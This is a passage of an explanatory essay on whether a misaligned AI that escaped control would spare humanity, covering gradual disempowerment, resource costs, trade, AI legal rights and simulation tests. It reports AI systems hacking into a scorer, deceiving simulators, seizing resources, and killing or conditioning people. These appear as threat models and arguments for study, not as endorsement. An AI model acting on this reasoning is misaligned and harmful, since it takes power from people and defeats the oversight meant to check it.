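In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*, people might be richer than today but decide less and less. They could still vote, but politicians would rely on AI to advise them and to write and carry out laws. In *absolute disempowerment*, AIs would outbid people for land and energy until many struggled to afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in that situation to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence.

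The milder outcome could happen while AI still depended on millions of electricians and miners, and without any interruption to the power supply. A government funded by AI companies would have a reason to look after those workers but much less reason to listen to anyone else.

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, people could hand a great deal of work to AI and still keep the power to make important decisions, replace the systems they use and change their minds. Disempowerment becomes permanent only when they have no realistic way to take that power back. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, makes a similar distinction for individuals. Following an AI's advice doesn't in itself disempower someone, but it may if they end up with a distorted view of reality or make value judgements that aren't really their own.

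No single AI would be responsible for this kind of decline, so it would be hard to prevent by fixing any one system. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the prevention work would have to address how society uses AI and whether people can meet their basic needs.

### Would people let it happen?

The main objection is that people own the machines. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that someone who loses a salary can still receive income from shares, and that a capable AI could invest the money well. If AIs earned no wages, all income would go to human owners. If they did earn wages, governments could tax them. The paper accepts that this could leave a few people with most of the wealth, but does not accept that everyone would lose power.

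The critic also finds it hard to see how the leaders of a few countries and AI companies could lose control if their AIs did what they asked. Truthful assistants could warn these leaders, who would be few enough to reach an agreement. The critic guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

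But ownership is only as secure as the government that enforces it. A worker whose savings are stolen can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on investments may have nothing left. People can also keep formal authority after losing real power. Britain's tax office collects money in the King's name, but he doesn't decide how to spend it. English kings lost their power partly through open conflict. Parliament's forces defeated Charles I and had him beheaded, and his son James II later fled the country.

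Even the objection's best case gives premise 4 little support. If a few hundred owners controlled everything, some people would still be in charge, but the rest of humanity would not govern itself.

The critic also tries to make the strongest case for gradual disempowerment. In this scenario, there are about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt their AIs for customers. Firms gain an advantage by using AIs that are slightly misaligned but don't seek power. People gradually accept that AIs spend resources on pointless projects of their own, and prefer assistants that don't tell them what they are losing. Those who object use AI less and fall behind. The critic finds this scenario more convincing than expected, but doubts that AIs would stay slightly misaligned for long, because millions of superintelligent AIs would be working on alignment.

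A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* thinks that *corrigible* AI, which lets people correct it, would solve the problem. That depends on which people can correct it. An AI that accepted correction only from a government department might shift power from citizens to the department.

Others doubt that the public would remain passive. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe how a loss of influence feeds on itself, but leave out strikes, political movements and other resistance that could slow or reverse it. People also act on what they expect. A rumour that a sound bank will fail can make customers withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Similarly, people who expected AI to take their jobs might fight it long before it could. Jedlička thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause some of the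 most serious disruption.

If people resisted, they would have a better chance of keeping their influence, but they would also be more dangerous to an AI that wanted to survive, which would give it more reason to control them.

The table gives the selfish reasons that a single AI would have while it depends on human labour and afterwards. People might still protect these things themselves, and an AI that cared about people would have other reasons to help.

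| What people might want it to protect | Would it have a reason to? | Until when? |
|---|---|---|
| Working infrastructure | Yes, for the power, factories and transport that it uses | As long as it uses them, though it may later need only those that serve machines |
| Freedom from catastrophe | Yes, for disasters that would reach its power, chips or workers | Until it could survive the disaster and recover without people |
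| People's safety | Yes, for the workers it needs and those who support them, but only weakly for others | Until it could replace those workers |
| People's self-government | Only where free people are useful enough to outweigh the threat they pose | Perhaps never, or until it needs their labour but not their judgement |

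## What reasons would an AI have to spare people once it no longer needs them?

An AI that could run its own power stations and chip factories might still spare people, because doing so would take very few of its resources, but it would need some reason to do so. Writers have proposed several selfish reasons, including trade, research and insurance. Most of them weaken as the AI becomes more powerful, or would lead it to keep only a few people.

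### What sparing people would cost

Suppose an AI wants as much energy as possible and surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. To keep the Earth alive, it would have to leave a gap for sunlight to pass through. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc with a radius of about 6,370 km, 150 million km away. Its share of the sunlight is the area of that disc divided by the area of a sphere with a radius of 150 million km:

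πr² ÷ 4πd² = (6,370 ÷ 300,000,000)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

The gap would therefore cost the AI about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output.

People could survive on much less. Yudkowsky (2024) points out in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts. That is roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing their food takes far more, because crops store only a small part of the light they receive.

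The AI might not want to stay on Earth. Stock argues that AI does best in a cold vacuum and has no use for water, so it would prefer space and have no reason to compete with us for Earth. But moving away wouldn't protect people if the AI then took the sunlight. Soares notes in *But why would the AI kill us?* that the Earth would freeze if an AI enclosed the Sun without leaving a gap.

Besides losing some light, an AI that wanted to keep the Earth habitable would have to build more slowly, because factories that grew as fast as possible could ruin the climate. Christiano, replying to Soares, guesses that this would delay it by something more like a month than a year. Each year of delay puts about one part in five billion of the reachable universe out of range, so a month would put about one part in 60 billion out of range. Overall, he thinks killing everyone would increase an AI's resources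 by only a billionth to a trillionth.

### Is a low price enough?

Yudkowsky argues that an AI won't spare the Earth just because it could easily do without the sunlight that falls here. It would also have to want to spare it. He compares this to the wealth of Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods billionaire, who had about $170 billion when Yudkowsky wrote his essay. The Earth receives about the same fraction of the Sun's light as $77 is of that fortune. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but that doesn't mean he will.

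Yudkowsky disputes some people's hope that an AI would be satisfied with a few gigawatts and ignore the rest of the Sun's output. He argues that if an AI escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, its developers would count it as a failure and build another. An AI with a hundred goals might also be satisfied on 99 of them and still want all of the Sun's output for the last.

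Soares adds that an AI indifferent to people would have two reasons to kill them. The first is that living things contain energy. He recalls, without rechecking the figure, that burning everything alive on a square metre of land yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight there. The AI could use both the Sun and the biosphere.

The second reason is that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the AI even if people themselves don't. Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI to kill people than to watch them forever. A commenter thinks watching them would be easier than Soares suggests, because even several superintelligent guards for every person wouldn't use much energy compared with the person's own body, and the AI would already have similar guards elsewhere.

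Soares expects people to fare like horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the invention of the car. Horses are still around largely because some people like having them around. He thinks an AI that liked having humans around would spare them too, but that nobody knows how to build such an AI.

Christiano agrees that an AI would need some motive to spare people, even if doing so took few resources, but he argues that a very weak one would be enough. If killing everyone would gain the AI only a trillionth of its resources, the AI would only have to value their survival slightly more than that to spare them. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend far more than that on protecting wildlife, helping aliens if they met any, or honouring gods they don't believe in. He thinks an AI's preferences are likely to be messy, as ours are, and sees no good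 reason to be confident that none of them would favour the civilisation that created it. However, an equally slight preference for being rid of people could lead the AI to kill them.

Soares accepts that an AI might well care a little about something resembling humans, but he doubts that this would save existing humans. An AI that liked conversation, for instance, might replace us with programs that were better at it. He compares this to people who decide to preserve nature but also want to end the suffering of wild animals. They might change nature so much that its animals would barely resemble those alive today.

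Both positions therefore depend on what the AI would care about, and we can't work that out from the amount of sunlight at stake. Christiano has the better argument against near-certain extinction, since a very small amount of the right kind of concern would be enough to spare people. But Soares gives a good reason to doubt that the AI would have the right kind, because a little concern could lead it to preserve people, a modified version of them, or only a recording of them.

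### How likely is mass death?

Christiano thinks there is about a 50% chance that billions of people die if AI takes over, most likely because of a war between powerful AIs. A delay of a few days hardly matters to an AI with no rivals, but it could decide who wins a war, so each side might strip the Earth of resources as fast as it could. Soares thinks long wars over resources are unlikely because he expects one AI to gain a decisive lead quickly.

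Christiano's other main worry is an AI barely strong enough to take over. It might kill people to carry out a threat, or because it had no other reliable way to stop them from fighting back. A much stronger AI could protect itself from people with almost no effort. Some AIs might also have particular reasons to harm people, such as wanting to turn the Earth into a giant data centre, being too impatient to wait a month, or disliking us. He considers all of these more likely than an indifferent AI killing people for their resources.

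Another commenter first estimated a 50% chance that a misaligned AI that took over would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that it would then kill everyone. They later lowered the first figure to about 20%, with a 40% chance that more than half of humanity would die. These are personal judgements that no experiment has tested. Christiano says he would consider even a 10% chance of billions of deaths unacceptable.

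### Could people earn their keep?

An AI might have reason to spare people if they worked for it, and their work could be worthwhile to the AI even if it did every job better than they could. Economists explain this by *comparative advantage*, the principle that a task is best left to whoever gives up least by doing it. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give the example of a lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour. She could do her tax return in half an hour, while an accountant would take an hour and charge $300. She still does better to hire the accountant, because she can earn $500 in the half hour she saves.

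They then imagine an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible but is short of computer chips. Using chips to steer a repair robot would take them away from finding primes, so the AI might instead offer people something, perhaps the formula for a vaccine, in exchange for maintaining its servers. There are infinitely many primes, so it would always have a better use for its chips. As it got better at finding primes, each hour of chip time would be worth more, and so would the human labour that freed up that time.

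This arrangement works only if people live on things that the AI has plenty of. People don't need AI chips to survive, but they do need energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would do better to take over the power supply and let people starve. They suggest that a very capable AI could end the shortage by inventing fusion reactors. But the AI might use the new energy to make and run more chips, and energy could then remain too valuable to leave to people.

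Comparative advantage also has a more basic limit. It compares trading with leaving each other alone, but a powerful AI could also take what people have. Suppose a person's work is worth 1 unit a day to the AI, but the land, food and energy that keep the person alive would be worth 5 units a day if the AI used them for something else. Taking the resources would gain the AI 4 more units a day than trading. Even if it used up 1,000 units seizing them, after 250 days it would be better off than if it had traded.

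The person couldn't solve this by accepting lower wages. The AI would pay at most 1 unit for a day's work, while the resources the person needed for that day would sell for 5. Yudkowsky makes the same point about horses, which could still work after cars arrived but whose work was often worth less than their hay. He also observes that European settlers could have traded peacefully with Native Americans, but often valued their land more than their labour.

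A person who already owned enough land and energy wouldn't have to earn anything, as long as the AI respected ownership, which is a matter of law.

### Would legal rights for AIs keep the peace?

Salib and Goldstein propose giving advanced AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue anyone who harms them. Companies already have these rights. Without these rights, a misaligned AI would have little to lose by fighting, because its developers could switch it off or reprogram it whenever they liked.

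They describe this situation as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. In their example, people and the AI each get 3,000 units if they leave each other alone. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. The AI therefore does better by attacking whether people stay peaceful (5,000 instead of 3,000) or attack (1,000 instead of nothing). The same is true for people, so both sides attack.

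A contract banning attacks wouldn't help, because a victim that had been destroyed couldn't sue. But courts could enforce small contracts, such as one exchanging computing time for a medicine. Suppose each deal is worth 3 units to each side. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001 units, which is more than it could have gained by attacking at the start.

This result depends on how much the AI values later deals. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally only mean that more deals were needed before peace became the better choice. But if the AI valued each deal 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3,000 units, so it would attack. It would prefer trade only if the reduction were below 0.06% per deal. That limit allows a discount of almost 20% a year if there is a deal every day, but only 0.06% a year if there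 is one deal a year.

The example also treats victory as a one-time gain, while trade brings repeated gains. If the AI could put captured resources to use, victory would bring repeated gains too. If it gained 5 units from those resources in the time it took to gain 3 from a deal, trade would never catch up, and a more patient AI would have more reason to attack.

Trade must also have no known end. If both sides knew which deal would be the last, each would gain by attacking just before it. Expecting this, each would attack before the previous deal, and so on back to the start. An AI that planned to replace its last human workers on a certain date would have this problem. Even without an end date, each side would do best to attack if it expected the other to. Salib and Goldstein think granting AIs rights could help by showing them that people intend to cooperate.

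There is evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the general idea, but they involve groups of people with broadly similar abilities, and neither group could replace the other's workers by copying software.

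### What happens when one side is much stronger?

War destroys things, so there is usually some agreement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a war that would destroy 20% of all resources. If each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect an average of 40% of the original resources from fighting, so both would prefer any agreement that gave them more than that.

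Now suppose the AI has a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1% of resources. Fighting would give the AI about 98% on average and people about 1%. Peace could still benefit both sides, but only if people kept no more than about 2%. That might be enough for everyone to live well, particularly if the AI had made the world much richer. But as the AI's victory became more certain and less destructive, the share it had a selfish reason to leave people would shrink to nothing.

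Stock imagines how an AI could defeat humanity while avoiding most of the usual losses of war. For a century, the AI helps people automate every farm, factory and power station, and then it switches everything off. Stock expects 95% of people to die within months, without attacking the machines, because they wouldn't know what had happened. The AI could later restart its equipment almost undamaged. Stock doesn't think an AI would have a good reason to do this. Salib and Goldstein suggest that people facing defeat could destroy resources the AI wanted, but people would do that only if they realised they were at war.

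Salib and Goldstein accept that legal rights would make no difference to an AI powerful enough to defeat people with almost no losses. They expect the rights to matter for AIs that are dangerous but could still lose badly. Even then, an AI might use its property to become more powerful until it no longer gained from peace. To reduce this risk, they would make its rights depend on the AI not increasing its ability to harm people. They also advise against giving AIs a right to copy or improve themselves, or to keep secrets from people.

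These limits would help only while someone could enforce them. A court can take a company's money because the government behind the court is stronger than the company. If an AI were stronger than every government, it would keep its contracts only as long as it wanted to. Legal rights could therefore help while the AI still depends on people, and perhaps for a while afterwards, but they offer little protection against an AI that has already escaped human control.

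### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

Another argument for peace relies on how people treat other species. We look after bees because they pollinate our crops, avoid jellyfish because they sting, and pay almost no attention to plankton. We could do great harm to all three, but we haven't tried to exterminate any of them. Greater power might not change this. A diver with an advanced weapon could kill every jellyfish in the sea, but it would be easier to kill only the one in the way. Similarly, new technology could make people easier for an AI to avoid as well as easier to kill.

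Bees are a poor guide to how an AI would treat people once it no longer needs them, because we protect bees for their usefulness. Jellyfish and plankton are better examples, but they live in places that we mostly don't want for anything else. Rainforest species have fared worse. The people who clear the land usually have nothing against the animals there, and many would struggle to name them. We have cleared land faster as our machines have become more powerful.

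Jellyfish also can't build a rival to humanity. If they could, we would be much less willing to leave them alone. Past coexistence therefore shows that a large gap in power doesn't always lead to extinction, but we can infer little from it about how a stronger side would treat a weaker one that occupies useful land and could build a dangerous competitor.

### People as something to study

An AI that didn't need human labour might still want to learn from people. *AI Needs Us?* argues that it couldn't do this with simulations alone, because some systems are too sensitive to predict. In billiards, tiny errors grow with every collision. Predicting the ninth collision would require including the gravitational pull of someone standing beside the table, and predicting the 56th would require including every particle in the universe. By this argument, a superintelligence that can't predict billiard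 balls can't fully predict a society either, so it will have to watch a real one.

This explains why people would remain surprising, but many other things are surprising too. A commenter points out that the only way to learn more digits of pi is to keep calculating them, and that an AI could use the atoms in our bodies to build computers for this. The essay's author replies that a superintelligent AI would care more about complex things, such as human society, than about pi. Another reply is that an AI could create things far more complex and interesting than anything that exists now.

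Even an AI that wanted to study people might not need many. A commenter suggests that it would need some real humans to check that its simulations were accurate, and could then do without them. It might also create thousands of planets where people lived apparently normal lives under an artificial sky, like the hero of the film *The Truman Show*.

An AI that spared people in order to study them might leave them free in their daily lives, because interfering would spoil the results. But it would have no reason to keep them safe. If it wanted to know how societies respond to a famine, it could learn more by letting one happen than by preventing it. It might even cause one, as medical researchers infect mice to study a disease.

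Elon Musk proposed a version of this idea when he launched his company xAI in 2023. He wanted to build an AI that was as curious and truthful as possible, because he thought a superintelligence would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* quotes his comparison of Earth with Mars, which he considers far less interesting.

Humanity may be more interesting to an AI than Mars, but less interesting than a planet full of new minds that the AI had designed to surprise it. *maximal curiousity is not useful* also distinguishes two reasons for wanting the truth. People usually want it because it helps them predict things and achieve other goals. An AI that was curious for this reason could stop studying people once it knew enough about them. Some people want knowledge for its own sake, like a child who loves dinosaurs. But that child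 can be happy with fossils and books, so even an AI with lasting curiosity about people might not keep any of them alive.

### People as a backup

An AI might also keep people in case its machines failed. A huge solar storm, for example, could damage electronics worldwide but leave human brains unharmed. The essayist who writes as "A. Nobody" imagines a population of caretakers who would repair the AI after such a disaster. They would be useful because people are good at improvising.

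The AI would have reason to keep this population small, because every extra person would use resources and make a rebellion more likely. If a few thousand people are enough to repopulate a planet, as Vermeer's team at RAND estimated, a similar number might be enough for a backup, leaving the AI with no use for the other eight billion.

Nobody expects the caretakers to live comfortably, because contented people would be more willing to restart the AI. The AI might avoid changing their genes to make them obedient, since this could damage the problem-solving ability that made them useful. Instead, it could raise them to believe that life without it would be unbearable. After a few generations, they might be unable to imagine living any other way. Limits on having children would be the hardest thing to make them accept, as past attempts to control human reproduction have led to widespread anger.

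Making people useful also conflicts with making them safe for the AI. After a disaster, the caretakers would have to understand the AI well enough to repair it, and for the first time they would have the power to leave it switched off. A. Nobody therefore considers the whole scenario unlikely. The AI could probably build better backups, such as shielded robots in a deep mine, and might find even a small risk of rebellion unacceptable.

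### An AI that thinks someone is watching

An AI might also spare people because it could not be sure that it had really defeated them. It might instead be in a simulation designed to test it, a possibility Bostrom discussed in *Superintelligence*. Christiano suggests that people who kept control of their AI could run such simulations and reward AIs that treated the defeated humans kindly. He thinks people would gladly give up more than a billionth of the universe to survive, so they could set aside resources for the reward.

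The AI wouldn't have to think a test was likely. If q is the chance that it is being tested, L is what it would lose by failing, and c is the cost of sparing people, it gains by sparing them when:

q × L > c

Suppose the AI would give up 4.5 parts in ten billion of what it has by sparing the Earth, and would lose everything by failing the test. It would then spare people if it thought the chance of a test was above about one in two billion. If it would lose only a thousandth of what it has by failing, the chance would have to be above about one in two million.

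But the AI would have to guess what the test rewarded. Someone might be testing whether it would use every available resource efficiently, and might punish it for leaving a gap in its solar collectors. If both kinds of test seemed equally likely and equally important, their incentives would cancel out. People have an obvious reason to reward kindness, so the AI might consider tests of kindness more likely. However, it might be able to tell that its world wasn't a simulation, or pass the test by keeping only a handful of people alive.

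An AI that expects to be judged also won't necessarily behave better. The agents that broke into Hugging Face apparently did so mainly to learn how their scorer worked. An AI that suspected it was in a simulation might similarly try to find or deceive whoever was running it.

An AI might also spare people because real, distant civilisations could judge it for how it treated them. Bostrom has suggested that a new superintelligence could have reason to follow norms set by older and more powerful civilisations. If it expected to meet them one day, it might not want to be known for exterminating its creators. It could also hope to gain something from them. Soares considers it plausible that an AI would record people's brains and sell the recordings to aliens who wanted to bring those people back to life. But the AI could still kill everyone after making the recordings, and people would then be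 preserved only as recordings until someone bought them.

All of this depends on beliefs we can't check and aliens we have never seen. One commenter on Soares's essay objects that hoping for help from aliens amounts to giving up, because it leaves people almost nothing to do to improve their own chances.

### Preparing to live with an AI that nobody controls

The AI researcher Hiroshi Yamakawa thinks people should prepare for this situation. In *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches* (2024), he assumes that people may be unable to control or stop a superintelligence, and that it will want to preserve its software and hardware. He asks how humanity could then survive while keeping as many of its present values as possible. He accepts that superintelligence may be more than a century away, or that someone may find a way to control it, in which case this work would be unnecessary.

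He divides the research into three areas. The first would study what a superintelligence is likely to want, including what use it might have for people and when that use would end. For example, early versions of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, learned from records of human games. The second would look for ways to influence a superintelligence, such as simulating societies of AIs to find out when they become altruistic. The third would help people adapt by finding new sources of purpose after the end of ordinary work, spreading power among many institutions, and perhaps settling in space.

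Some of these proposals could work against each other. Yamakawa suggests that people might develop weapons that could disable a superintelligence, or pretend to have hidden off switches, to encourage it to become more robust. He warns that this could destroy its trust in them. Doing this could also give an AI that no longer needed people a reason to remove them, which is the danger Soares describes.

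In June 2025 Yamakawa's approach led to a public appeal, *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto*, which calls for humans and AIs to live together and protect each other's well-being. Its early supporters included the mathematician Shunichi Amari and Yampolskiy, who elsewhere warns that a hostile AI could wait decades before striking. The announcement describes the aim as equal coexistence and links it to a Japanese tradition of welcoming robots as companions.

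A commenter objected that people could not coexist equally with a superintelligence unless they first learned to align or control it, because it would otherwise eventually do something catastrophic. Another replied that the manifesto supports more work on alignment, and that Yamakawa admits people would have little to offer an all-powerful AI. In this view, the research is mainly for cases in between, where an AI is neither fully aligned with people nor indifferent to them. Christiano's argument also gives the most hope in these cases, because a superintelligence that cared about people even slightly could let them live without giving up much, and research done beforehand might affect what kind of life it let them have.
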